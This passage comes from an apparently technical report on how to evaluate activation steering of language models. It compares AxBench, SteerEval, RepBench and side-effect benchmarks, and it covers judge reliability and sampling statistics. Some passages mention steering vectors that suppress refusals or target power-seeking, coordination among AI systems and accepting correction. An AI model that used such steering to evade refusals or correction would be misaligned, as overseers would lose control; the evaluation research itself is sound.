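### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs, and they chose features and labels differently. They used Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each SAE feature's activity predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each of 11 forums. They steered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with each of these features at 20 strengths on 20 instructions.

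In several forums, the SAE features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA and far above the 0.17 in the table, but they still did worse than prompting. The researchers also tested 100 random features with their original labels, and these scored about as badly as in AxBench. So the original result holds up, and the improvement came from choosing different features and labels.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven, however, because the two methods were tested on different concepts. In AxBench, LoRA had to steer towards whatever concepts it was given. Jørgensen and Hansen first looked for concepts that the SAE represents well, then compared the SAE's score on those with LoRA's AxBench score on the original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they are easier, so LoRA might have improved too if the researchers had rerun it.

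In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also let the SAE use the training examples to pick the best feature for each assigned concept. On the 9B model, this raised detection from 0.65 to 0.92 but left steering at about 0.16. Being free to choose the concept therefore seems to have helped more than being free to choose the feature. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Jørgensen and Hansen also used a larger SAE, with about 131,000 features. AxBench picked a steering strength for each concept, which rules out their other explanation for its low scores, that it used one strength for all features. Their method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

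Both papers' findings about SAEs can be true. A typical SAE label poorly predicts what the feature will do when amplified, while the best 50 in a forum work fairly well. Which result matters depends on the claim. If a developer says users can steer with any concept in its library, the evaluator should test typical concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's result would support only the claim that the library contains some good ones.

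The dispute also shows how much a ranking depends on the work that goes into each method. AxBench tested SAE features without first filtering them by quality. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did filter the features of a different SAE before using them to train a model. It removed those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, and kept 16,261 of 65,536 (25%). If the share is similar for other SAEs, a random draw of SAE labels consists mostly of features that a careful user would discard.

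Castillo and colleagues also point out that the methods need different amounts of data and training. LoRA needs a separate training run for every concept, difference of means needs the 144 examples, and prompting needs one sentence. A ranking that ignores these differences favours the more demanding methods, which makes the success of prompting more impressive.

### What later benchmarks changed

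Xu and colleagues built SteerEval partly in response to AxBench. They objected that labels of SAE features don't define behaviour, and that AxBench's instructions are unrelated to the concepts. SteerEval has 72 explicit targets covering personality, sentiment and features of language, with eight targets in each area at each of three levels of detail. For example, the broad target might be to say things redundantly, the middle one to paraphrase each statement immediately, and the exact one to include the characters "(i.e.,".

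For each target, a language model wrote questions and pairs of answers. One answer in each pair shows the behaviour and the other doesn't, but they otherwise differ as little as possible. The model also rewrote the questions so that they wouldn't hint at the target. People then checked the data. Each target has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing.

Difference of means averaged 1.98 out of 4 on this benchmark, or 50% of the points. The closely matched pairs probably give cleaner vectors than AxBench's examples, and the broad targets may be easier than SAE labels. The questions also explain part of the difference, because questions that suit a behaviour tend to bring it out. Without steering, the same model already averaged 0.81 overall and 1.61 on the broad sentiment targets. An evaluator who uses such questions has to report the unsteered score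 next to the steered one.

Difference of means failed on SteerEval's exact targets but worked at the middle level. RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of answers, did better on exact personality targets, scoring 2.12 on Gemma, but only 0.71 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.86 on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting scored above 3 on these targets for all three models. The exact level is a somewhat artificial test, since a developer could pass it by directly raising the probability of a few tokens. The middle level is probably closest to what users want. Each group has only eight targets, though, so one or two unusual ones can noticeably shift an average.

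In AxBench and SteerEval, a language model wrote both the training texts and the test texts, so a direction that detects only that model's writing habits could still pass the detection test. To address this, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) require at least two independent public datasets for every target in *RepBench*. They went through 13,427 papers about benchmarks, grouped what those benchmarks measure into 182 categories, and found suitable texts for 94 of them, such as mathematical reasoning and social bias. After the first search, 21 targets had only one dataset, so they searched again until each had a second. The median target has three datasets.

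The rule allows a harder test, in which a method learns a direction from all but one of a target's datasets and is then tested on detecting the target in the remaining one. When every method used the same layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, difference of means and a probe both reached an average AUC of 0.78, and a single SAE feature reached 0.68. In AxBench, difference of means had reached 0.94 on that model. The targets differ, so the change of source between training and test data may not explain the whole drop, but we would expect a drop if some of the success in AxBench came from the style of the texts.

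Using more datasets also improved the directions. Li and colleagues took 16 targets with at least six datasets each, divided each target's datasets into two groups, and tried to match each target's direction from one group with its direction from the other. They found the right match 21% of the time with one dataset per group and 34% with three, compared with 6% for guessing. However, in a similar test with all 94 targets, matching by hidden states was right 12% of the time and matching by simple word counts 10%. Much of what carries over between datasets may therefore still be vocabulary.

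Most of this evidence concerns reading rather than steering, but Li and colleagues repeated two published steering experiments with their own data in place of the original examples. In one, which changed how often a model refuses requests, steering produced the intended behaviour on 82% to 91% of prompts. In the other, steering kept 78% of the original effect.

An evaluator can take the examples for building a vector from one source and the texts for testing it from another, even though 33,000 concepts are too many to find two public datasets for each.

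### Which concepts to test

The evaluator should draw most concepts at random from the whole library, because steering may fail more often for some concepts than for others. Suppose steering fails for 10% of the most common quarter of the concepts, 20% of the next quarter, 35% of the third and 65% of the rarest. The failure rate for the whole library is 32.5%, but if the developer suggests familiar concepts like "football" and "tax law", the evaluator might find a rate of 10%.

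A developer that considers some labels too vague or duplicated to test fairly can remove them, but it has to do so before the draw and then advertise the smaller number. If Guide Labs excluded half of its concepts from the test, it could no longer say that users can amplify 33,732 concepts. The evaluator can also ask two people to mark unclear labels before any steering, and report the failure rate with and without those labels.

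Concepts drawn at random from the library can't reveal what it lacks, so the evaluator needs concepts from elsewhere, such as from people who would use the model at work. A housing lawyer might ask for "retaliatory eviction". If the closest label is "landlord disputes", the evaluator should steer with that and have the judge model score the output against the original request. If no label is close, the evaluator should report that as a result. Steering with a difference-of-means vector for the same concept would then show whether the model can't be steered toward it or the library just lacks a label.

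The sample will also contain few concepts that matter for safety. If 1 concept in 200 has to do with deception, flattery or refusing requests, a sample of 300 will include only one or two. Yet people most want reliable control over these concepts, and success at steering topics is weak evidence that steering will work for them. A model can mention football just by using football words, but to be less flattering it has to disagree with a user who is wrong. The evaluator should also choose a group of abstract and safety-relevant concepts by hand, and report its results separately because the group isn't representative of the library.

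Some of the concepts need to stay secret. AxBench's concepts and training examples are public, so a developer can train on them, perhaps unknowingly if text collected from the web includes them. Jørgensen and Hansen had a similar problem because they adjusted their method using benchmark scores. They sensibly made those adjustments on one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four forums for the final test.

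Outsiders can't check a test they can't see. To address this, the evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the secret list at the start, so that nobody can swap concepts later, and release most of the list with the results. The evaluator can keep the rest secret to test the next version of the model. If the failure rate then drops from 33% to 10% on the published concepts but stays at 33% on the secret ones, the developer has probably trained the model on the published concepts.

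### Instructions, baselines and tuning

A benchmark should include both unrelated instructions like AxBench's and matching questions like SteerEval's, because they test different things. Unrelated instructions show whether steering can introduce a concept that wouldn't otherwise appear. But they are a poor test of behaviour that only some prompts call for, such as admitting uncertainty, which a model has no reason to do when asked for a poem about spring.

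The evaluator should also compare each method with the unsteered model, a random direction and difference of means. Difference of means takes little compute, so this comparison shows whether the developer's special architecture or training improves steering enough to justify the extra effort.

Prompting is the baseline that developers are most likely to leave out, because it often beats steering. A customer who wants text about tenancy law will ask for it, and has no reason to pay for steering that does worse. Jørgensen and Hansen write that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how a model works inside. Castillo and colleagues still treated prompting as the strong baseline in November 2026, and their specially trained model only roughly matched it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

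Every method should get the same number of training examples and the same number of tuning attempts. AxBench tried 14 strengths for the steering methods but only one prompt per concept, written by a language model. This didn't change which method won, but it could if the results were closer. A fair test would try as many prompt wordings as steering strengths, on the same instructions.

Choosing the layer is also a form of tuning. In *RepBench*, difference of means reached an AUC of 0.83 on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct at its best layer and 0.78 at the layer used to compare all methods. If one developer reports results from the best layer and another from a fixed layer, that 0.05 difference could determine which method ranks higher.

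An equal budget can still be unfair to a method that needs careful tuning. The evaluator can reduce this unfairness by letting the developer tune the method on practice concepts, within the budget, before the test starts.

### Leaving out the prompts that don't respond

Choosing concepts and prompts carefully is of little use if evaluators then remove the failures. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) introduced a method that adjusts the steering strength to each prompt. Their evaluation concentrated on "steerable" prompts, typically those for which steering shifts the model's preference between two answers by more than 0.2 logits. They say they did this to measure the best alignment steering can achieve. Their method scored 1.150 on Gemma-2B, compared with 0.606 for RePS.

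The 0.2 cut-off is a problem because it depends on the result. Suppose a steering vector is useless and shifts the preference at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The preference will shift by more than 0.2 in the intended direction on about 345 of 1,000 prompts. If we keep only those prompts, the useless vector appears to work on every one, with an average shift of 0.53.

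Becker and colleagues report that about a quarter of their prompts resisted steering. If those prompts had been included with scores of 0, the average would fall from 1.150 to about 0.86. That is still above 0.606, so leaving them out may not explain the whole lead. The two scores also aren't comparable because the paper combines the ratings with a more lenient average than AxBench does, and it steers towards behaviours, such as seeking power, rather than SAE labels.

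In the same paper, the researchers also chose which steering vectors to report by their results. They built vectors for ten behaviours and tried each one on the test prompts for all ten. For coordinating with other AI systems, they report that steering moved the model in the intended direction on 76.6% of prompts, but that figure came from a vector built for a different behaviour, accepting correction from people. The vector built for coordination succeeded on 44.8%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Across the ten behaviours, the reported figures average 74%, while the vectors built for each behaviour average 57% on their own prompts.

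Evaluators can exclude prompts for reasons that anyone can check before steering, such as a question in the wrong language. They can also study the prompts that respond to steering, as long as the main score includes the others. They can prevent most problems with prompt selection by fixing the list of prompts in advance and scoring every answer, with 0 for answers that are empty or unreadable. If several vectors are available for a concept, evaluators should choose both the vector and the steering strength using instructions kept separate from the scored prompts.

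### A sampling plan for 33,000 concepts

Here is how an evaluator could apply this to Steerling-8B. Its 33,732 concepts come from hundreds of millions of tags, as Madsen and colleagues report, so some will have far more text behind them than others. The evaluator ranks the concepts by the number of annotated passages and divides them into four equal groups, from common to rare. Once Guide Labs has frozen the model, the evaluator draws the concepts:

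| Group | Number | How to choose them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 30 | At random, then removed from the library list | Tuning and testing the setup; never scored |
| Main sample | 300 | 75 at random from each of the four frequency groups | Failure rate for the whole library |
| Outside concepts | 60 | 30 from people who might use the model, 30 from *RepBench*'s targets | Gaps in the library |
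| Abstract and safety-relevant | 40 | By hand, before any steering | Behaviour that a random draw would mostly miss |

If steering fails for a third of the concepts in the library, a sample of 300 will give a failure rate within about 5 percentage points of the true one, 19 times out of 20. Within a frequency group of 75, the margin is about 11 points, which is small enough to show whether rare concepts fail much more often than common ones. The size of the library hardly affects these margins, so 300 concepts would also be enough for a library of 3 million.

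Each of the 400 scored concepts gets 16 instructions, half unrelated to the concept and half chosen to suit it. The evaluator uses six of the 16 for tuning and ten for scoring, and compares five conditions: no steering, a prompt, Guide Labs' steering, a difference-of-means vector and a random direction. The evaluator tries eight wordings of the prompt, and eight strengths each for Guide Labs' method and the difference-of-means vector. The random direction uses the strength the evaluator picked for Guide Labs' method, so that both disturb the model equally.

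- Tuning: 400 concepts × 6 instructions × 8 attempts × 3 methods = 57,600 texts
- Scoring: 400 concepts × 10 instructions × 5 conditions = 20,000 texts

That makes 77,600 short texts, which a few graphics cards could probably generate in a week or two. The difference-of-means vectors also need examples. For the main sample, the evaluator could take 72 per concept from Guide Labs' annotated passages and have a language model write another 72, so that no vector depends on a single source. LoRA would need 400 separate training runs, so it makes sense to try it on only 40 randomly chosen concepts from the main sample, if at all.

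After the test, the evaluator publishes 200 concepts from the main sample and keeps the other 100 secret for the next version of Steerling. The published failure rate should come from the main sample alone, because adding the 100 hand-picked concepts would make it unrepresentative of the library.

If the budget is too small, the evaluator should use fewer instructions per concept before using fewer concepts. Scoring 30 concepts on 100 instructions each takes as many texts as scoring 300 concepts on 10, but it raises the margin of error on the failure rate from 5 percentage points to about 17. With only 30 concepts, the evaluator could not tell a library in which a fifth of the concepts fail from one in which a third do.

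## Scoring steered text and measuring reliability

The sampling plan for Steerling-8B produces 20,000 texts, too many for people to read, so a judge model has to do most of the scoring. Its ratings determine which steering strength the evaluator picks, which method ranks first and how many concepts fail.

### From three ratings to one score

AxBench's judge model gives each output separate scores from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. Castillo and colleagues describe the concept scores as 0 for absent, 1 for mentioned and 2 for clearly incorporated.

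Gibberish can get a high concept rating. Castillo and colleagues used difference-of-means vectors to steer a finetuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model. At the steering strength with the highest concept rating, the steered text averaged 1.11 for the concept, compared with 0.45 for prompting, but only 0.15 for following the instruction and 0.03 for fluency.

*AxBench* combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

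combined score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), or 0 if any rating is 0

A fluent, helpful answer that never touches on the concept has ratings of 0, 2 and 2. The harmonic mean of these is 0, while an ordinary average would be 1.33, which is too high. Because the ratings are whole numbers, the combined score of a single output can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

This formula is worth checking in AxBench itself, because Becker and colleagues describe their own combination of the same three ratings as a geometric mean, the cube root of the product. The two means are close for a single output. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a harmonic mean of 1.5 and a geometric mean of 1.59. They can differ much more when applied to average ratings. If a method averages 0.2 for the concept and 1.9 for each of the other two ratings, the harmonic mean is 0.50 and the geometric mean is 0.90.

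### Why the order of averaging matters

An evaluator can combine the ratings of each output and then average the results, or average each rating across outputs and then combine the averages. Suppose there are only two ratings, concept and quality, and the evaluator combines them with a harmonic mean. Half of a method's outputs get (2, 0) because they are about tenancy law, the intended concept, but unreadable. The other half get (0, 2) because they are well written but about something else. Both ratings average 1, so averaging first gives the method a score of 1. But none of the outputs is usable, and each has a harmonic mean of 0, so combining first gives the method a score of 0.

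Averaging first always gives a score at least as high as combining first, and the choice can change which method scores higher. If every output of method A gets (1, 1), A scores 1 either way. If half of method B's outputs get (2, 1) and half get (0, 2), B scores 1.2 when we average first and 0.67 when we combine first.

Madsen and colleagues published two scores for Steerling-8B after mid-training. Averaging each rating across outputs and then combining the averages gives 1.148, while combining the ratings for each output and then averaging gives 0.963. AxBench also combines the ratings for each output first, so 0.963 is closer to its method, although Guide Labs' score has no separate rating for following instructions. For prompting, the technical report gives only the score from combined averages, which was 1.156 before mid-training. Scoring both steering and prompting output by output could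 therefore reverse their ranking or widen the gap between them. If an evaluator publishes the ratings for every output, readers can calculate either score.

### Where judge models go wrong

An answer can score well on the rubric just by mentioning the concept. An ordinary answer that mentions it once should get ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for a combined score of 1.5. No method in AxBench averaged more than about 1.1, so adding one sentence about the concept to the end of every ordinary answer would probably have scored higher than all of them.

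Guide Labs' rubric reserves a 2 for text with "multiple explicit supporting details", so a list of typical words might earn full marks. The evaluator can check for this before the real scoring by giving the judge three test texts: one with a pasted-on sentence, one that only lists typical words, and one that is plainly about tenancy law but avoids those words.

Because rubrics differ in this way, the same text can get a 1 from one judge prompt and a 2 from another. The evaluator can reword the prompt several times without changing its meaning and grade a few hundred outputs again. If two methods swap places, the difference between them is too small to report. (A fixed list of phrases is worse, as the parser in the triage study showed.)

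A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. GPT-4o-mini both wrote AxBench's training examples and graded the steered outputs, according to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a suite of steering tests that uses the same judge. A method that learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini could have gained points for style. *MetaSteer* (2026), which introduces a steering method, notes that one model often both generates and evaluates the outputs in steering research. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the examples.

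AxBench also uses the judge's scores to choose the steering strength, so any weakness in the judge affects the tuning as well as the final scores. Using a different judge for tuning would help.

Comparing a judge's ratings with people's shows whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. Castillo and colleagues had three people rate 150 outputs without knowing where they came from, and compared the ratings with those of their judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. The judge was too lenient about instructions. People rated 22 outputs as unrelated to the instruction, and the judge gave only one of them a 0. This matters a lot when scores are combined with a harmonic mean, because a single 0 makes the combined score 0. The judge was too strict about fluency, giving 15 outputs a score of 2 when people gave 88 outputs that score.

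*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports similar leniency in a larger check. The researchers scored 1,200 outputs themselves, again without knowing their origin. In 176 cases, they rated the relation between the instruction and the text as weak when the judge had rated it as strong.

### What checks against people have found

Most checks are smaller than that. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a single annotator, who agreed with the judge 94% of the time. *MetaSteer* also used one person. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), on diffusion language models, used two of its own researchers. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) asked people which of two answers emphasizes a given value more, and *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) asked people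 to rate the quality of analogies.

| Study | People and outputs | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | 5 people, 30 outputs each | Correlation 0.58 | Correlation 0.57 |
| Castillo and colleagues, concept | 3 people, 150 outputs | 60% identical | 54% identical |
| Castillo and colleagues, instruction | Same | 53% identical | 35% identical |
| Castillo and colleagues, fluency | Same | 42% identical | 59% identical |
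| *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* | 4 people, 240 comparisons | Kappa 0.51 | Kappa 0.41 |
| *Steering Without Breaking*, fluency | 2 people, 100 outputs | 73% | 66% (kappa 0.24) |
| *From Geometry to Behavior* | 15 people, 90 outputs | Correlation 0.66 | Not given |
| *MetaSteer* | 1 person, 50 outputs | Correlation 0.70 | Impossible to measure |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 person | 94% | Impossible to measure |

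Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, so it can be much lower than the raw percentage. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, a judge and six annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer 86.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.71 because they would have agreed in roughly half of the cases by chance.

The 94% doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' judge is the best in the table. Their judge mainly had to decide whether the concept was present and whether the text was still coherent, which is easier than choosing among three grades. They also used only one annotator, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed with the first. The figures from *Steering Without Breaking* are probably a little high too, because the annotators saw the judge's answer and marked whether they agreed with it.

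Researchers often accept a judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is reasonable when people agree well. Castillo and colleagues do this, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* relies on AxBench's figures in the same way. But on following instructions, Castillo and colleagues' annotators gave identical ratings only 35% of the time, and picking among three grades at random would give 33%. Their ratings did correlate, though weakly (0.32), so some annotators may just have been stricter than others. Either way, matching these annotators is weak evidence that a judge is good. Before making this comparison, the evaluator should improve the rubric, with examples for each grade, until people using it agree well.

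Judge models can also disagree with each other. In the study of emphasis on values, agreement between judge models (kappa 0.39) was lower than agreement between the main judge and people. An evaluator should check a narrow win with a second judge before reporting it.

### How many human labels a check needs

If a judge and a person agree on 80% of outputs, the margin of error for that estimate is 11 percentage points with 50 outputs, about 6 with 150, and 4.5 with 300.

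Adding more annotators doesn't make up for having too few outputs. The annotators in *From Geometry to Behavior* gave 1,318 ratings, but they rated only 90 different outputs. The researchers sensibly averaged the ratings for each output before calculating anything, and the correlation of 0.66 still had a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.76. The correlation also varied between the three steered models, from 0.50 for Llama to 0.81 for Qwen.

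The overall agreement rate matters less than whether the judge's bias is the same for every method. If the judge scores every method 0.4 points too high, the ranking is still right, but if it scores only steered text too high, the ranking may be wrong, and a check that pools all outputs could miss this.

About 300 outputs would be a sensible minimum for the Steerling-8B test: 100 each from Guide Labs' steering, prompting and the random direction, with every output from a different concept. Two people rate each output without knowing the method or the judge's rating, and a third settles disagreements. If the difference between the judge's rating and the human rating has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, 100 outputs are enough to estimate the judge's average bias for a method to within about 0.14 points. Halving that margin requires four times as many outputs.

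At two minutes per output, each of the two people needs about 10 hours. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, needed less labelling because one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled only 100 of those. That was enough to find that the judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did (kappa 0.52 and 0.54 for one of the labels).

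### Reliability is more than a mean

Suppose two steering methods both average 1.0 on 100 concepts. Method A works on half of the prompts for every concept. Method B works on every prompt for 50 concepts and on none for the other 50. A developer could sell method B with a list of the 50 concepts it works on, but users of method A could not rely on it for any concept.

To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to report the share of concepts that pass a preset level and the spread across prompts within each concept. For example, an output could count as a success if its concept rating is 2 and neither of its other ratings is 0, and a concept could pass if at least 8 of its 10 scored outputs succeed. Almost no concepts would pass with method A, while half would pass with method B.

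Ten outputs are too few for a firm verdict on any single concept. If steering really works on 70% of prompts for a concept, the concept still has a 38% chance of passing. With 20 outputs and a pass mark of 16, the chance is 24%. An evaluator who wants to publish a list of working concepts should use new prompts to retest the concepts that passed.

AxBench partly measures reliability by reporting how often each method beats the SAE feature for the same concept. On Gemma-2-9B, difference of means had a win rate of 64% at one layer and 52% at another. But a method can win most of these comparisons and still be useless if the SAE feature is worse. Guide Labs' technical report can't show how much results vary across prompts, because its test used a single prompt.

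### Steering that backfires

The evaluator should also report how often steering pushes the output the wrong way. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat with difference-of-means vectors on sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. According to Braun's summary, the effect varied widely from question to question, and steering made the intended answer less likely for a significant portion of them. Tan and colleagues called such questions "anti-steerable".

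Part of the variation came from the models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data was balanced. But the behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in the other as well, so Tan and colleagues attributed much of the variation to the datasets. They also found that vectors transferred less well to a new setting when the model's unsteered behaviour there differed from its behaviour in the original setting. This is a problem because people usually want steering to produce something the model doesn't already do.

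Later work, including experiments by Braun and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues, has confirmed the problem but not solved it. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict the failures. Braun and colleagues found a partial predictor in the directions of the differences used to compute each vector, but Gao and colleagues cite work in which such indicators did not consistently match the results.

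Gao and colleagues argue that the outcome for a single prompt cannot, in principle, be predicted from the directions researchers usually measure. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more concepts than that, some must overlap, so a push towards one concept also pushes others. Whether these side effects help or hinder depends on the mix of concepts already in the prompt, and observers cannot always tell different mixes apart.

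The researchers tested this on Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B with 100 concepts. For each prompt, they measured the direction from the model's ordinary state to its state when told to express the concept, and recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared. If that direction determined the outcome, prompts with similar directions should need similar strengths, but the correlation was −0.034, which is practically zero. So this plausible predictor fails. A better one may exist, but until somebody finds it, an evaluator has to measure how often steering fails.

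How often a steering vector pushes the wrong way depends on the spread of its effects as well as their mean. If a vector shifts the preference for the intended answer by 0.5 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, it reduces that preference on 16% of prompts. With a standard deviation of 1, it does so on 31%.

Output probabilities are much better than ratings for counting these cases. An unsteered text about gardening already has a concept rating of 0 for tenancy law, so steering can't lower it. Sampled answers also add noise, as in the triage study. The evaluator should compare the probability of the intended answer (or of words typical of the concept) with and without steering, and do the same for a random direction.

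Becker and colleagues multiply the share of anti-steerable examples, the judge's ratings and the average shift into a single score. Such a score may be useful for tuning a method, but in a report a large average shift can hide a high share of anti-steerable examples, so that share should be reported separately.

### How much 2,000 outputs can show

Outputs for the same concept tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated outputs. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

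design effect = 1 + (outputs per concept − 1) × correlation within a concept

With 100 concepts, 20 prompts each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 2,000 outputs therefore carry as much information about the average as about 300 independent ones (2,000 / 6.7). If scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the margin of error on the mean is 0.08 points, but an evaluator who ignored the correlation would report 0.03.

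| Concepts | Prompts per concept | Outputs | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 811 |

With 100 concepts, the last column cannot exceed 333, however many prompts are used. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the evaluator should estimate the actual correlation from the practice concepts.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses a bootstrap, which avoids having to assume a correlation. This method draws whole concepts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original, and then recalculates the score. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the margin of error. As the researchers point out, this covers only the uncertainty from the choice of concepts. The scores would also change if the evaluator generated the texts again or used another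 judge.

To compare two methods, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores for each concept and bootstrap those differences, which removes the variation caused by some concepts being harder than others. Castillo and colleagues compared their specially trained model with prompting this way on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their model's concept rating was 0.11 higher over 100 concepts with 10 instructions each, but the 95% interval ran from just below 0 to 0.23, and they rightly treated the lead as noise. They would have needed about 530 concepts to narrow the interval to ±0.05.

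### What a test without failures shows

A developer may report that steering never failed in 20 trials. If the true failure rate were 14%, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. So 20 trials without a failure rule out only rates above 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If one trial fails, the evaluator needs 473 in total. (A handy approximation for the case without failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

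These figures assume independent trials. If results for the same concept again have a correlation of 0.3, 300 successes from 15 concepts with 20 prompts each provide only as much evidence as about 45 independent successes. They rule out failure rates above roughly 6.5%. To support a claim about the whole library, the evaluator needs successes on 299 different concepts. Even then, up to 1% of Steerling-8B's labelled concepts, or 337, could fail.

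The judge's mistakes matter more as the claimed failure rate gets smaller. In the check by Castillo and colleagues, people found no trace of the concept in 60 outputs, but the judge gave 15 of these a concept rating of 1 or 2. Of the 90 outputs in which people did find the concept, it rated 12 as 0. A judge like that would miss many failures and count some successes as failures. To support a claimed failure rate below 1%, people have to read every output the judge counts as a failure and at least 299 randomly chosen outputs it counts as successes, and all of those successes have to be real.

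## Testing for side effects and for changed conditions

A steering method can do well on a benchmark and still fail in use. AxBench, for example, tunes the steering strength for each concept, uses clean, short instructions, and rates only the steered text. A customer may need a single strength that works for every concept, will write messier prompts, and would notice if the model also got worse at arithmetic or started flattering people.

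Tuning the steering strength separately for each concept can hide a failure. If "tenancy law" works only at strengths from 1 to 2 and "football" only from 3 to 4, both concepts pass, but no single strength works for both. Guide Labs' fixed target for the effect on the logits may help, but the evaluator still has to check that it works for every concept.

### Measuring what else changes

The researchers behind *Does Steering Break Your Model?* built a suite of 15 measures, released in October 2026. They tested 23 methods and a random control on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, using 500 concepts. One measure is the judge's concept rating, and eleven cover side effects:

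- the judge's ratings for following the instruction and for fluency
- tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and instructions that a program can check
- two measures of social bias and one of truthfulness
- how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones

The other three measure how well steering carries over to new languages and how much it depends on the training examples. To save computing time, the researchers ran the four most compute-intensive test sets on a fixed subset of 50 concepts.

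The average loss is the mean of eleven losses, each divided by the range of its scale. For example, if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, the loss is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. A-PSR, a method that learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the hidden states, raised the concept rating by 1.30 on the larger model, with an average loss of 0.12.

No method that edits hidden states achieved both a higher concept rating and a smaller average loss than prompting. This result depends little on how the measures are weighted. The researchers drew a million random weightings, and the result held in more than 99% of them on both models. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, it still held in 89% of draws on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

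However, some users would accept the extra damage because A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did. The result shows only that users can't avoid the damage by switching from prompting to one of these methods.

The average can also hide a severe loss on a single measure. If one measure fell from perfect to zero and the other ten stayed the same, the average loss would be 1/11, or 0.09, which is less than A-PSR's. Gains on some measures can also cancel losses on others. Some weak edits improved the smaller model's score on the knowledge test, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. An evaluator should therefore publish the result for each measure separately.

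The random control did very little damage, but this doesn't show that pushes as large as the developer's are harmless. The researchers chose the control's strength as they did for the other methods, by taking the highest combined score, and for a useless direction that rule favours a weak push. To measure the damage from pushes of the developer's size, the evaluator needs to make the random push equally large.

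### Behaviours that ability tests miss

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, provides good evidence that a developer cannot rule out side effects from steering by showing that exam scores stayed the same. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to three models to suppress refusals, reduce false statements or reduce bias. They then measured other behaviors that they had not tried to change, using 18 datasets in all.

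Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average in every case. Social behaviours such as flattering the user or favouring a brand were affected most, worsening by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals made moral judgements up to 26% worse. Steering against false statements shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another, so testing one model wouldn't have shown which way the other would shift.

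Because such shifts go both ways, Siu and colleagues square the changes, average them, and take the square root. If three behaviours change by +10, −10 and 0 points, the ordinary average is 0, but this measure gives 8.2.

The effect on reasoning may be small partly because the researchers discarded any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, steering against refusals and false statements worked better, but side effects often more than doubled. An evaluator should ask whether a developer measured its published side effects with filtered settings and whether the product uses the same filter.

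The researchers also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the ones the method was meant for. For refusals, this worked as well as steering on every prompt and had far fewer side effects. It did poorly for bias because questions about bias look much like ordinary questions, so the steering switched on too often. An evaluator should test such a method on ordinary prompts that resemble the target prompts.

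### Keeping the setting and changing the prompts

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose one strength per method on separate data and kept it for all later tests. They used two-choice questions about eight behaviours and measured the average probability of the intended answer. A method has to pass three tests, with thresholds set on separate data:

| Test | Main requirements |
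|---|---|
| Control on plain prompts | Probability of at least 0.70 and a gain of at least 0.15, with little variation |
| General ability | Accuracy on other tests falls by no more than 2 percentage points |
| Changed prompts | At least 80% of the probability remains, even for the worst change |

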